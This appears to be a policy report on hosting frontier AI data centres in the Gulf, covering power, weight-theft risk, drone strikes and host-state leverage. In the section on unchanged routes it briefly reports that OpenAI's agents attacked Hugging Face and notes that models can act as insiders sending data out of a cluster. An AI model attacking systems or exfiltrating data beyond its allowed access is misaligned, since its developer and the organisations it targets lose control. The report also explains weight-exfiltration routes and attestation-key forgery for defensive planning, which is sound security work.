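At $6.1 billion, the project would still cost less than a quarter of the $26 billion that Epoch AI estimates for the servers and networks in a gigawatt of IT capacity. Supplying a 5 GW load would take five such projects, with 26 GW of panels in total. Land and construction time might prevent this, though the cost probably would not.

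### A dusty night in August

If a dust storm halved the panels' output for one day in August, they would generate 14.3 GWh, of which 11 GWh would go straight to users and 3.3 GWh into the batteries. Including charge left from the night before, the batteries could deliver about 7 GWh. They would run out at about one in the morning, about six hours before the panels could take over again. A second day of dust would be worse because the batteries would start it empty.

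Other plants have to run in those hours. Abu Dhabi is adding a 1 GW gas plant at Al Dhafra for data centres, according to The National. Gas turbines can run all night, but they lose power in hot air, so a tenant should ask whether the 1 GW applies at a summer temperature or at the 15 °C used in manufacturers' ratings. The Barakah nuclear plant is steadier, and its four reactors have a capacity of about 5.6 GW and supply nearly a quarter of the country's electricity. But homes and businesses already use that electricity, so other plants would have to replace any that went to a data centre.

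At the summer PUE of 1.39 from the earlier example, Stargate UAE's full gigawatt of computers would need 1.39 GW. Al Dhafra could provide 1 GW, and the rest of the grid would have to supply 0.39 GW. That seems manageable, especially as forecasters can usually predict a dust storm early enough for operators to start other plants. With 5 GW of computers, the campus would need almost 7 GW. The rest of the grid would then have to supply about 6 GW, more than the whole output of Barakah.

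Air conditioning demand in the emirate probably peaks in the afternoon, when it is hotter and offices are open, rather than at three in the morning, as IT Business Net reports. Overall electricity demand is probably lower at that hour, which would free some gas plants for the campus. But August nights are hot and humid enough to keep air conditioners running, and the humidity makes cooling towers less effective. EWEC would have to show that it has enough spare capacity at night as well as in the afternoon.

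A tenant can reduce its exposure by agreeing in advance to pause training before it pauses inference. The developer could also send some users' requests to other countries, if it has spare chips there. Diesel generators could cover a short gap, though a gigawatt of them would be expensive and need a lot of fuel.

Saudi Arabia uses roughly twice as much electricity as the UAE and generates nearly all of it from gas and oil. If Humain's target of 6 GW by 2034 is IT load, then at a PUE of 1.25 it would need about 66 TWh a year at full load, or around a fifth of the country's present use. The 2034 date leaves time to build power plants, but Humain also wants 1.7 GW in 2027, and plants to supply that in the summer heat would already have to be finished or well under construction.

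The Saudi sites also differ in climate and water supply. Riyadh's dry air suits evaporative towers, but its desalinated water comes from the coast hundreds of kilometres away. Oxagon, on the Red Sea, has seawater at hand but more humid air. Humain would therefore need a separate cooling plan for each, and a good PUE at one would be little evidence of how the other will perform.

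## How a foreign site changes the risk of weight theft

A site with enough power and cooling may still be a bad place for a model if someone there can copy its weights. Copying the weights leaves the original file in place, so the developer may not notice the theft and has no way to get the copy back.

Most discussion of weight theft builds on *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), which draws on interviews with more than 30 experts in security and AI. It focuses on weights because they contain the results of all the computing, data and research that went into a model. To run stolen weights, a thief needs only chips and the model's architecture (the way its calculations are arranged), which the structure of the weights may reveal. The developer can't monitor the stolen copy or restrict what people do with it. According to RAND, at least one of the most capable models of its time had leaked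 by 2024.

The potential harm has grown since then. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that its Astra model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step. Anyone with the weights could use Astra this way without OpenAI's knowledge.

### What there is to steal

A site used for training holds more than the finished model. Developers regularly save the weights during a run so that they can resume after a failure, and someone else could run any of these saved versions, called checkpoints. A checkpoint from late in the run may be almost as capable as the final model, and the developer may not yet have trained it to refuse dangerous requests. The site also holds training code and data, which could help a rival learn to build its own models.

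Methods are even harder to protect than weights. A few lines of code, a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can reveal one, according to *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026). The paper's main remedy is to divide up the knowledge so that few people or systems hold a complete method. A developer could do this by keeping its researchers at home and sending the foreign site only finished programs, but these would still contain part of the method.

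| Work at the site | Weights on site | What else a thief could learn |
|---|---|---|
| Serving users | Full weights of every model served | Architecture, software for running the model efficiently, users' questions and answers |
| Research inference | Often those of unreleased models | Current experiments, artificial training data |
| Training | Checkpoints and the final weights | Training code, data and methods |

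A promise to use a site for "inference only" offers limited protection. If the promise also rules out research inference, it keeps unreleased models and most training methods off the site. But the site would still hold the served model, probably in many complete copies. If each of the roughly 1,400 servers in the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE ran one copy of a model, a thief would need to steal the weights from only one of them.

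### Five kinds of attacker

RAND sorts attackers by their resources and defines five security levels (SL1 to SL5) by which attackers each level should probably stop. Each level includes the defences of the levels below it.

| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some of the defences it adds |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Basic access controls, login with more than a password |
| SL2 | Professionals making a moderate or untargeted effort | Guards, visitor logs, encrypted transfers |
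| SL3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders, such as disgruntled employees | Software that lets staff use the weights but makes copying difficult; searches for unauthorised devices |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Hardware limits on outgoing data, confidential computing |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, supervised access for everyone |

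The same state can appear in both of the last two rows, depending on how badly it wants the model. The leading states can each run more than 100 standard operations a year but only a handful of top-priority ones. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) compares a top-priority operation to an effort by 1,000 experts working for years with a budget of up to $1 billion. The draft standard comes from the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group that wants developers to be able to reach RAND's highest security level by 2028 or 2029.

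RAND's experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 require but disagreed about higher levels. Some thought SL3 defences would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the most capable states. They also agreed much less about break-ins, supply chains and spies, the routes a move abroad affects most, than about hacking. Estimates of how much risk a foreign site adds are therefore very uncertain.

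### The levels developers claim

Developers don't say publicly which of RAND's levels they meet, according to *Security*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI. Their commitments have often been modest. In 2025, Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* found that Google DeepMind planned only SL2 security for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI had not committed to any concrete security measures, even for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. OpenAI has since strengthened its defences, and SiliconANGLE reported in August 2026 that it was placing particular emphasis on encrypting Astra's weights.

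Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) recommends security roughly in line with SL4 for the whole industry once models can automate AI research or replace the scarce experts needed to develop new biological or chemical weapons. Anthropic commits to keeping or improving its existing protections, which it calls ASL-3, and to researching stronger ones, but it doesn't promise to reach the recommended level alone. GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* explains that the company used to promise to pause if it couldn't meet its own requirements, but now argues that it might fall behind if competitors don't match some of those requirements.

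In its *Frontier Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic says it expects its current protections to stop most attackers but "cannot assure a specific level of effectiveness against future attackers". In October 2026 it added goals for the physical security of data centres, with a target date of July 2027, because it is building more of its own. An official reviewing a foreign site should therefore ask what defences the building has, since a developer's general policy may include little about them.

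### Routes that open up abroad

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights. Building abroad mainly affects those that require someone to get near the machines or influence the people who work at the site.

The operator decides who can get physically close to the servers, and a liquid-cooled hall needs plumbers and electricians as well as computer technicians. At Stargate UAE, many of these workers may be employed by Khazna. Thiergart and colleagues would let only the most thoroughly vetted people enter without an escort, and always in pairs. Everyone else, including suppliers, would need an escort. A tenant can put this rule in its contract, but it also needs its own staff on site to enforce it, including during emergency repairs at night.

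Builders have access even earlier, and can hide devices in a building or leave weaknesses in its networks. The draft SL5 standard calls for radio shielding, double-door entrances, and continuous walls, floors and ceilings. Developers have to plan these years ahead because they are hard to add later. The first two buildings at Stargate UAE were already standing when the draft appeared in March 2026. The designers may have included similar measures anyway, but OpenAI would now find it difficult to add any that are missing. Developers of American sites that were already under construction would have the same difficulty.

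Building abroad has less effect on the risk from compromised hardware. Chips shipped to the Gulf pass through more warehouses and another country's customs, which gives attackers more chances to tamper with them. But American data centres also depend on chips made in Taiwan, and a flaw planted at the factory would affect sites in both places.

Local staff are a larger concern. A spy can bribe or threaten an employee, or get an accomplice hired. This happens everywhere, but a foreign employer usually knows less about its local staff and may have to rely on the host government to check their records. The host can also put pressure on them, for example through their families or, for foreign workers, their residence permits. Thiergart and colleagues doubt that companies can vet people well enough for SL5 without help from a government, and at a foreign site the government best placed to help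 is the host's.

The operators of some Gulf sites take these risks seriously. Georgia Adamson of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a think tank, visited a data centre in the UAE and told The Cipher Brief in 2025 that many of its controls were robust. She said many of these sites bar Chinese nationals. That keeps out the most obvious suspects, but China could recruit someone of another nationality.

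A foreign site changes the risk most by exposing the weights to the host's intelligence service. RAND mostly assumes that a foreign state has to steal the weights in secret. A Chinese team breaking into a building in Texas would have to avoid the American police, but an Emirati team in Abu Dhabi could have the help of the local police. RAND warns that weights are significantly harder to secure in countries whose intelligence services have a history of such operations on their own soil. A building with SL3 defences may therefore offer less than SL3 protection against the host state.

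The host also has reasons not to steal the weights. The UAE gave up AI ties with China to get American chips, and it could lose future shipments if a theft were discovered. The threat of losing shipments deters the host most while it still needs more chips and believes it would be caught. It does less to deter an individual official who wants to sell a copy of the weights, and G42's past ties to China make that possibility harder to dismiss.

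The home state is also less able to catch a thief abroad. Yusuf Mahmood of RAND told Transformer that weights would be "significantly harder" to secure there, and Konstantin Pilz said one reason is that American intelligence has limited reach. In the United States, the FBI can get a warrant to search a building and arrest a suspect. American agencies have more legal freedom to spy on foreigners abroad, so they might still learn of a plot, but they would need the host's help to stop it. Norway would probably help. The UAE might too if the thief worked for China, but not if the thief worked for the UAE itself.

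### Routes that stay the same

Hackers can attack a network from anywhere, using stolen passwords or flaws in common software. Employees at headquarters with access to the weights pose the same risk wherever the servers are. Some of RAND's experts thought weights could not be secure unless developers limited access to a few dozen people at most, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Developers sometimes also keep weights on researchers' own computers, according to *Security*, and these may be easier for a thief to reach than any data centre.

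AI models can now act as insiders. After OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026, OpenAI paused research runs in which its frontier models could execute code or use tools with internet access. It later restored some of this work under tighter controls. A model with too much access could send data out of a cluster as easily in Texas as in Abu Dhabi, so both sites need these controls.

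### Limits on outgoing data

Weights are very large files, and a model's answers are small. A developer can therefore install hardware that limits how much data leaves the site each second. Suppose a model has a trillion one-byte weights, or 1 TB, and the site sends out a million tokens a second at about 4 bytes each:
- 1 million tokens × 4 bytes = 4 MB a second
- 1 TB ÷ 4 MB a second = 250,000 seconds, or about 2.9 days

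Without a limit, a connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry the model's weights out in 80 seconds. With a cap of 4 MB a second, the theft would take almost three days and use all the allowed capacity, so users would get no answers and somebody should notice. A thief who used only a tenth of the cap would need 29 days but would be harder to spot.

The cap only slows theft, which gives the developer more time to detect it. RAND notes that most intrusions by advanced groups, such as state hackers, go undiscovered for years, so a few days or even a month may not be enough. The developer also needs automatic checks, such as comparing the data that leaves the site with the answers users should have received.

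How much time the cap buys depends on the work:

| Work at the site | Cap | Time for 1 TB to leave |
|---|---|---|
| Serving 10 million tokens a second | 40 MB a second | 7 hours |
| Serving 1 million tokens a second | 4 MB a second | 2.9 days |
| The same, with three-quarters of the output removed first | 1 MB a second | 11.6 days |
| Training, with only status reports sent out | 10 kB a second | 3.2 years |

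The third row is possible because many models write out long reasoning before they answer. Thiergart and colleagues suggest removing this reasoning before the output leaves the protected area. They also warn that a cap works only if the model is much larger than the output the site has to send, so a very busy site needs other defences.

A training site can have a very low cap on its outbound data rate because it has little to send until the run ends, when couriers can carry the weights out on encrypted drives. This wouldn't work for a run split across several sites, because their machines have to keep exchanging results. The cap also wouldn't protect training methods, since a thief could send out 5 MB of training code in a little over eight minutes at 10 kB a second.

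RAND's experts disagreed about these limits more than about most defences. Some thought they would be extremely useful and cause little disruption, while others thought they would be ineffective and severely disrupt legitimate work. Judging by the figures above, both could be right, depending on the site. A foreign site adds a further difficulty, because anyone who controls the network room may be able to bypass the cap, and anyone who can leave with a drive doesn't need the network. The tenant would therefore have to control the device that enforces the cap, the cables around it and the searches at the exits.

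### Confidential computing and physical attacks

Encryption protects weights on a drive or on their way across a network. To calculate, however, a chip needs the actual numbers, and on an ordinary server an administrator with full control can read them from memory. Confidential computing uses hardware to keep the administrator out. In a complete system, it works like this:

1. The developer sends the weights to the site in encrypted form and keeps the key at home.
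2. The chip produces a report on its identity and software, signed with a secret key that the manufacturer built in.
3. The developer's own computer checks the report, a step called attestation, and releases the decryption key only if the chip is genuine and runs approved software.
4. The chip decrypts the weights in a protected area, does the calculations there and encrypts whatever leaves.

Confidential computing protects the weights from the operator's administrators, from malicious software elsewhere on the server and from someone who steals a drive. RAND's experts overwhelmingly saw it as an important next step, although it wasn't ready for everyday use in 2024. It can still fail if the approved software has a flaw, or if an attacker combines several permitted operations to extract the weights.

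A bigger problem for foreign sites is that the makers of these products don't claim to protect against physical attacks. Thiergart and colleagues also point out that the protections on Nvidia's Blackwell chips depend partly on the ordinary processor in the same server. In October 2025, researchers from Georgia Tech, Purdue University and the company Synkhronix published an attack called TEE.fail, which exploits both weaknesses. With physical access to a server, they intercepted data travelling between the processor and its memory and recovered secret keys from protected Intel and AMD processors, including some used to sign attestation reports. An attacker with one of these signing keys can make an unprotected machine look protected, so that the developer sends it the decryption key. The researchers showed that this could also defeat Nvidia's protection for AI chips.

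At an American site, a foreign spy would have to get into the building and work on a server without anyone noticing. A host that controls the building could keep a server for weeks without having to evade guards. Confidential computing is therefore least reliable against a host like this that wants the weights, and most useful when the operator is honest but might have a careless administrator or a hacked system.

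Better hardware could change this. Thiergart and colleagues want AI chips that protect their own memory without relying on the server's processor, and that erase their secrets if they detect tampering. Such features take years to develop, so for now a tenant needs its own guards, cameras and records of every server that leaves the hall. Anthropic has built a prototype that checks whether a model's outputs come from a particular set of weights. It could detect whether someone at a distant site had altered or replaced a model, but not whether they had copied it.

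### How much safer a domestic site would be

American sites are not secure against the strongest attackers either. Nevo wrote in 2025 that no existing facility could both make full use of frontier models and defend them against a top-priority operation by a highly capable state. The isolated networks that SL5 requires are still at an early stage. In May 2026, Anthropic doubted they would be feasible within one or two years. By October it had built prototypes and planned to run some inference in isolated environments soon, but it had not focused on corresponding physical security.

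Weak security at home makes the extra risk of a foreign site look smaller. Suppose that thieves have a 50% chance of stealing a model from a developer's offices and American sites over some period, and that a foreign site gives them a separate 10% chance:

- 1 − (0.50 × 0.90) = 55%

The foreign site raises the risk by only a tenth. If the developer cut the risk at home to 2%, the same site would matter far more:

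- 1 − (0.98 × 0.90) = 11.8%

The risk would now be almost six times the risk without the foreign site. These percentages are invented, but they show why "domestic sites fall short too" is a poor reason to approve a site that will operate for many years. If American security improves as planned, the foreign site could become the easiest place to steal the weights from.

Location also makes little difference against the weakest and strongest attackers, because an amateur would probably fail in either country and the most capable states might succeed in both. It matters most against attackers in between, such as a Gulf intelligence service that could not get into a building in Texas but could easily enter one in Abu Dhabi.

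A rival may not need the weights. It can use distillation, which means training its own model on another model's answers. According to *Global Compute and National Security* (Egan, 2025), this can produce a comparable model with a fraction of the computing. The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 a little over four months after OpenAI released o1, with about the same performance. Many people believe DeepSeek drew on OpenAI's know-how, perhaps through distillation or informal conversations in Silicon Valley, neither of which would have required access to a data centre.

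Stolen weights lose value quickly because rivals also catch up on their own. Egan cites research finding that the computing needed to reach a given level of ability halves about every eight months. After two years, training an equally capable model would take an eighth as much.

Distillation makes theft less attractive but doesn't fully replace it. A distilled model only imitates the original, whose developer can restrict the answers available for training the imitation. Someone with the weights of a model like Astra could try to remove its refusals and use abilities that OpenAI withholds from the public. Distillation also doesn't work on a model that outsiders can't yet query. Stealing an unreleased model or a training method would give a rival something it couldn't get from the public service. This risk supports Egan's proposal to keep frontier training in the United States and its closest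 allies.

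## Protecting a site from missiles, drones and cable cuts

An attacker who can't copy a model may still be able to destroy the machines that run it. In March 2026 Iranian drones damaged three Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres, two in the UAE and one in Bahrain. The data centres held ordinary cloud servers, but the attacks are the best available evidence of what a strike could do to a site like Stargate UAE.

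### The strikes of March 2026

The United States and Israel began striking Iran in February, and Iran retaliated against Gulf states that host American forces. At about 4:30 pm local time on 1 March, "objects" hit an AWS data centre in the UAE and started a fire, according to Amazon's first notice, quoted by 404 Media. The fire department shut off the building's power and its generators while it fought the fire, so the backup generators, which are meant for grid failures, could not keep the site running.

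Amazon named drones as the cause a day and a half later. It reported direct hits on two facilities in the UAE and a strike close to one in Bahrain, in a notice reproduced in w.media's *Three Amazon facilities impacted by drone strikes*. Amazon also said that the strikes damaged the structures and cut off power, and that water used to fight the fires caused further damage in some cases (quoted in Markovic, 2026, *Iranian strikes on AWS facilities left customer data beyond recovery*).

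AWS divides each of its cloud regions into availability zones, which are physically separate so that a failure in one leaves the others running. The strikes damaged two of the three zones in the UAE. According to IsDown's *Increased Error Rates* (2026), a third-party log of Amazon's notices, virtually every service in the region had problems, including rented servers, storage and databases, as did the console that customers use to manage their systems. Christian (2026), in *War in the Middle East, Damaged Data Centers, and Cloud Disruptions*, explains that the usual protection failed because the attacks damaged several sites at once.

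The physical damage to the computers may have been small. Centrum.cz's *Íránské drony vyřadily datová centra Amazonu* (2026) cites an internal Amazon document, obtained by Business Insider, according to which 14 racks of servers were out of service in the worst-hit building and another five were affected. Water had also leaked in, and the cooling had failed. The document describes the hit on a second building as indirect, which doesn't quite match Amazon's public notice.

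Repairs took far longer than the first notices suggested. On 30 April Amazon expected them to last several more months and advised customers to move their work to other regions, according to Khaleej Times' *Amazon says damaged UAE cloud region recovery to take several months*. Amazon had also stopped billing, and Developments Today's *A regional cloud outage turns into a long reconstruction job* (2026) repeats an estimate that waiving March's charges alone cost the company $150 million.

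In Bahrain, the war interrupted the repairs. Drone activity disrupted the region again on 24 March, and a second zone failed in April, which took the whole region offline. The closure of the Strait of Hormuz, the only sea route into the Gulf, also made shipping heavy electrical and cooling equipment slower and more expensive.

On 15 September Amazon announced that it could not recover data stored only in Bahrain or only in one of its three UAE zones. The damage in Bahrain "exceeded what our regional and multi-AZ services are designed to withstand", according to the notice quoted in CircleID's *AWS Says Iran Strikes Caused Permanent Customer Data Loss*. Six months after the strikes, Amazon was still working on the other two UAE zones and had promised its next update on Bahrain for early 2027.

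### Threats and attacks since

Iran has also threatened AI sites by name. In late March its Revolutionary Guards published a list of 18 companies they might target, including G42, according to EnterpriseAM's *Gulf champions and Western firms are staying the course on AI infrastructure* (2026). On 3 April they released a video singling out Stargate UAE. IBTimes UK's *Iran Threatens OpenAI's Stargate AI Data Centre in Abu Dhabi* (2026) reports that Iran threatened "complete and utter annihilation" if the United States attacked Iranian power plants or similar infrastructure.

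The video included a map of the site. Two people confirmed to Reuters, in the story carried by The Straits Times, that Stargate UAE is near Al Dhafra Air Base. The base hosts American troops, and Iran has targeted it during the war. Its air defences may also protect the data centre, but a weapon aimed at the base could miss and hit the data centre. A drone that came down nearby caused the first damage to the AWS site in Bahrain.

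A ceasefire in June lasted only weeks. The Houthis, an Iran-backed group in Yemen, then stepped up their attacks on Saudi Arabia. Their attack on Riyadh's international airport on 10 October killed at least 13 people and injured more than 300, according to The National. Saudi Arabia postponed its main investment conference, where Humain's chief executive was due to speak. The attack shows that the Houthis can reach Riyadh, where Humain is also building a site.

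The same month, Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, told Iranian state television that American-linked technology in the region worth more than $2 trillion was at risk. He said Iran had not yet made these assets targets, but that many cables, data centres and AI facilities would be destroyed if war broke out (quoted in ENTER.CO, *Irán amenaza con atacar los Data Centers de IA de EE. UU*). The speaker of Iran's parliament, Mohammad Bagher Ghalibaf, extended the threat to anyone in the region who gives money, land or energy to AI companies that help attack Iran.

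Iranian attacks on the Gulf resumed in November after a lull. Iran claimed two drone attacks on American radars in Bahrain within a week, but American and Bahraini forces said they had intercepted the drones (The National, *Iran attacks Bahrain in 'blatant challenge' to peace push*, 2026). On 21 November another attack set fire to a civilian industrial site in Bahrain (The National, *President Sheikh Mohamed holds talks with US Homeland security chief*, 2026).

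Rezaei repeated his threat to CNN on 30 November, predicting a crisis worse than that of 1929 if the United States resumed the war. IBTimes UK's *'Greatest Economic Crisis of the Century'* reports that he gave no details of specific sites. Stephen N R (2026), in *Iran threatens to turn America’s AI boom into an economic nightmare*, rightly doubts the prediction, since around half of the world's data centre market will be in the United States by 2030. But Iran could wreck a single campus without causing a depression. None of these reports mentions a strike on Stargate UAE.

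The danger to Gulf sites therefore depends heavily on US decisions. President Trump called a new war "highly unlikely" in early November, but he has also suggested he will resume the offensive if there is no deal by New Year. Epoch AI expects the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE to start running at about the same time.

### Why a few drones can stop a large site

Data centres are "soft targets", Sam Winter-Levy of the Carnegie Endowment told EnterpriseAM, because they are sprawling and visible on Google Maps. Leaving a site off public maps would achieve little, since commercial satellites photograph it during construction. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* adds that each data centre holds tens of thousands of AI chips in a single building, within range of cheap drones.

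An attacker doesn't have to hit the chips, because much of the equipment they depend on normally stands in the open:

| Equipment | Why it is outside | If an attacker destroys it |
|---|---|---|
| Transformers | They connect to high-voltage lines and need air to cool them | The site loses grid power |
| Generators and fuel | Exhaust, noise and risk of fire | The site loses its backup power |
| Dry coolers or cooling towers | They release the heat into the air | The chips have to shut down, even with full power |

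Large transformers can take more than two years to arrive, so a site that loses one and has no spare could stay closed for longer than it would after a fire in the server hall.

By a rough calculation, the stoppage could cost far more than the broken servers. The computing equipment in a 200 MW site costs about $5.2 billion, and the first part of Stargate UAE needs about 1,400 racks, so each rack costs about $3.7 million. Replacing 19 of them, the number mentioned in the Amazon document, would cost about $70 million. The whole 200 MW site costs an estimated $7.6 billion, or $127 million a month spread over five years. If losing those 19 racks shut the site down for six months, the idle time would cost more than ten times as much as the racks.

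### Undersea cables

Undersea cables carry most data between continents, and many of the Gulf's routes pass through narrow straits. Cables into the Gulf itself pass through the Strait of Hormuz, and many of those between Asia and Europe pass through the Bab al-Mandab, at the southern end of the Red Sea. In 2024, cuts to four cables in the Red Sea disrupted about a quarter of the internet traffic between Asia, Europe and the Middle East, according to CSIS's *If Compute is the New Oil*. The Houthis denied responsibility, and ships' anchors can also cut cables.

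Repair ships have to stay over a break for days, which would be dangerous in the Strait of Hormuz while there are mines in the water. The UAE also has a coast outside the strait, on the Gulf of Oman. Cables that land there can reach India without passing through Hormuz or the Red Sea, and lines across the country can connect them to Abu Dhabi. Traffic to Europe has fewer good alternatives to the Red Sea.

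Text needs little network capacity. A site that produces a million tokens a second sends out about 32 megabits a second. Even if users' questions and other overheads made the traffic 50 times larger, it would be 1.6 gigabits a second, a small part of what one cable can carry. A few surviving cables, or even satellite links, could therefore keep a text service running, though with longer delays. Video and the large files that AI agents work on would need much more capacity.

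A cable cut would not necessarily stop a training run at a single site, but the developer could no longer supervise the run or copy its results elsewhere, so a long cut in wartime would still be a serious problem.

### The redesign of the Abu Dhabi campus

Emirati officials began reviewing their AI plans soon after Iran's first attacks. In September 2026 Reuters reported, citing six unnamed people, that the 5 GW campus would probably become a network of data centres across the country. Officials were considering putting some underground and the most sensitive, such as those holding military data, inside mountains. The plans also included interceptors, jamming equipment, blast-resistant concrete, and backup power and cooling. Stargate UAE would go ahead with some changes to protect it from air attacks.

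G42 replied that work was "progressing as planned" and that the details were under continuous review. The two accounts are compatible, since construction of the first phase can continue while officials redesign the rest. Reuters could not establish how close officials were to a final plan or what it would cost. Stan (2026), in *The UAE is splitting up its $30bn AI data centre*, had no independent confirmation of the plan.

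EnterpriseAM ranks some of these measures from cheap to expensive but gives no prices. The costs of spare parts, duplicate equipment and dispersal in this table are rough judgements.

| Measure | Cost | Main benefit | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nets | Low | Stop or set off small drones before they reach equipment | Little use against missiles or heavy drones |
| Jamming | Low | Confuses drones that rely on radio or satellite signals | Some drones and missiles don't need these signals |
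| Spare parts | Moderate | Shorten repairs | Don't prevent damage |
| Duplicate power and cooling | Moderate to high | Keep the site running after one hit | An attacker can hit both sets if they stand together |
| Interceptors | High | Shoot down drones and missiles | Some get through a large attack |
| Underground halls | High | Protect computers from blasts | Cooling equipment still needs outside air |
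| Dispersal | High | No single attack destroys everything | More sites to guard and connect |

Even very good interceptors can fail. If each one has a 95% chance of stopping a drone and Iran sends 20 drones at a site, the chance that at least one gets through is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or 64%. At 99%, it is still 18%. Iran fired thousands of drones and missiles at its neighbours in the opening phase of the war, so 20 drones is a modest assumption. Falling wreckage can also do harm. Help Net Security attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone.

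Underground halls would protect the chips well, but pipes would still have to carry the chips' heat to coolers on the surface, which an attacker could see and hit. A developer that builds underground therefore also needs several separate groups of coolers, with valves that can cut off a damaged group before the whole system loses its water.

### What dispersal does to a training run

Chips that train one model together have to combine their results after each step. Suppose a developer trains a model with a trillion weights across four sites, sends 2 bytes per weight between them after each step and allows ten seconds for this:

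- 1 trillion × 2 bytes = 2 TB, or 16 terabits
- 16 terabits ÷ 10 seconds = 1.6 terabits a second

That is 16 times the capacity of a 100-gigabit connection, but a modern pair of optical fibres can carry more. Signals take about a thousandth of a second to travel 200 kilometres. Spreading a large training run across sites within the UAE is therefore possible, but more expensive and complicated. The sites could also work alone for many steps before combining their results, which would reduce the traffic but might produce a slightly worse model.

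Splitting a training run across four equal sites, instead of using one, would make interruptions more frequent. If each site has an independent 5% chance of going down during the run, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95⁴, or 18.5%. If one did go down, the developer could restart at the other three with three-quarters of the computing power, whereas losing its only site would leave it with none.

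However, the sites' chances of being hit are not really independent. Amazon had already spread its UAE region over three zones, and one series of attacks damaged two of them. Dispersal forces Iran to use more weapons, but the same war would still threaten every site. Each site would also need its own guards and protection against theft of the model weights.

### When hardening pays

An expected loss is the cost of an event multiplied by its probability. Nobody knows how likely another strike is, so the probabilities here are invented. The repair times and the costs of damage and protection are also invented.

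Suppose a strike on the first 200 MW of Stargate UAE would cause $500 million of damage and close it for a year. At $127 million a month, the idle year would cost about $1.5 billion, so the strike would cost $2 billion in total. At a 5% chance each year:

- 5% × $2 billion = $100 million a year
- $100 million × 5 years = $500 million

The owner could buy two kinds of protection. A basic package of spare transformers, duplicate cooling and nets costs $150 million. It shortens the closure after a strike from twelve months to four, which halves the cost of the strike to about $1 billion. A heavy package of interceptors and underground halls costs a further $1.5 billion and prevents four out of five strikes.

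| Chance of a strike each year | Expected loss over five years without protection | Net gain from the basic package | Further net gain from the heavy package |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | $100 million | −$100 million | −$1.46 billion |
| 5% | $500 million | +$100 million | −$1.3 billion |
| 20% | $2 billion | +$850 million | −$700 million |

The basic package pays for itself if the chance of a strike is above 3% a year. The heavy package pays for itself only above 37.5%, and an owner who expected that much risk would do better to build elsewhere. That threshold would fall to 7.5% if the same heavy defences could protect the full gigawatt, because there would be five times as much to lose. Defending one large campus with interceptors costs less than defending many small ones, so air defence and dispersal partly conflict. The UAE may pay for interceptors itself, since they can also protect the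 air base and nearby homes.

On the same figures, the UAE's estimated two-month lead over the United States in building data centres is worth about $0.9 billion for 1 GW, or $180 million for 200 MW. A strike risk of only 1.8% a year would cancel that gain over five years if the site were unprotected.

Insurance transfers the financial loss to an insurer but doesn't remove it. To break even, the insurer would have to charge at least $100 million a year in the 5% case, or 1.3% of the site's value. It would probably charge more, because one war could bring claims from many Gulf sites at once. EnterpriseAM reports a sharp rise in insurance costs but gives no figures. Ordinary property insurance usually excludes acts of war, so a buyer should check that the policy covers them, and that it covers lost income as well as repairs.

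### Lost service and lost training runs

When one site goes down, a developer that serves the same model from several countries still has the model but loses computing capacity and has to send users' requests elsewhere. Careem, a Middle Eastern online platform that used AWS, moved its systems to another region overnight and reported a full recovery the next day. Moving 200 MW of AI work would be harder because spare chips are scarce. If OpenAI lost that much, about a tenth of its capacity at the end of 2025, users might face slower answers or stricter limits for months.

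A strike on a training site can destroy work that exists nowhere else. Suppose it hits on day 60 of a 90-day run at the 200 MW site. Without a copy elsewhere, the developer loses 60 days of computing, worth about $250 million, and has to start again. If couriers take a copy out each week and need two days to deliver it, the developer loses at most nine days, worth about $38 million, and could resume at another site. After a nine-day loss, the remaining 39 days of work would take 78 days at a site with half the computing power.

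The copy must be outside the region. MongoDB's status log *Impaired Cluster Operations* (2026) shows that users of its databases in Bahrain could not move them or use backup and restore. A second site in Riyadh would be a poor backup for Abu Dhabi because the same war could damage both. As well as the weights, the copy must include material such as training data, code and the records needed to resume the run.

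Sending backups off-site conflicts with one of the best defences against theft, a limit on outgoing data. A full backup of a training run can be about ten times as large as the weights alone, or 10 TB for a model with a trillion one-byte weights. At the limit of 10 kB a second suggested earlier, sending it would take 32 years. Raising the limit would help a thief as much as the developer. Couriers with encrypted drives avoid this problem in peacetime, but an attack may close the airport. A developer that wants to train in the Gulf should therefore plan a land route or set up a separate encrypted link that only its staff at home can open.

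An attack also weakens a site's ordinary security. Guards may have to leave, and firefighters from the host state may need to enter the server hall immediately. Model weights in a chip's memory disappear when the power goes off, but weights on drives remain, so the developer needs to encrypt the drives and store the keys in another country. After a strike, the developer should account for every drive before it lets anyone remove the damaged servers.

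## What a host state can demand or withhold

A host state can shut down a data centre without force or espionage, because it controls the electricity, the border and the courts. Brookings warns that hosts could use this control to influence American decisions in a diplomatic dispute, and that moving the computers elsewhere would be expensive. The host's leverage depends on what each side could do without, and for how long.

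### The host's instruments

| Instrument | How a host could use it | How soon it hurts |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity supply | Order the utility to cut or ration power | At once, or when the generators run out of fuel |
| Electricity price | Raise the tariff or add grid charges | With the next bill |
| Permits | Refuse the next building, or suspend an operating licence | Months for an expansion, days for a running site |
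| Visas | Turn away foreign engineers | Weeks or months, as repairs pile up |
| Taxes and fees | Tax profits, electricity or imported chips | Within a year |
| Seizure | Take over the site, or forbid the owner to remove its chips | At once |
| Legal orders | Demand users' data, or tell the operator to block a service | Days |

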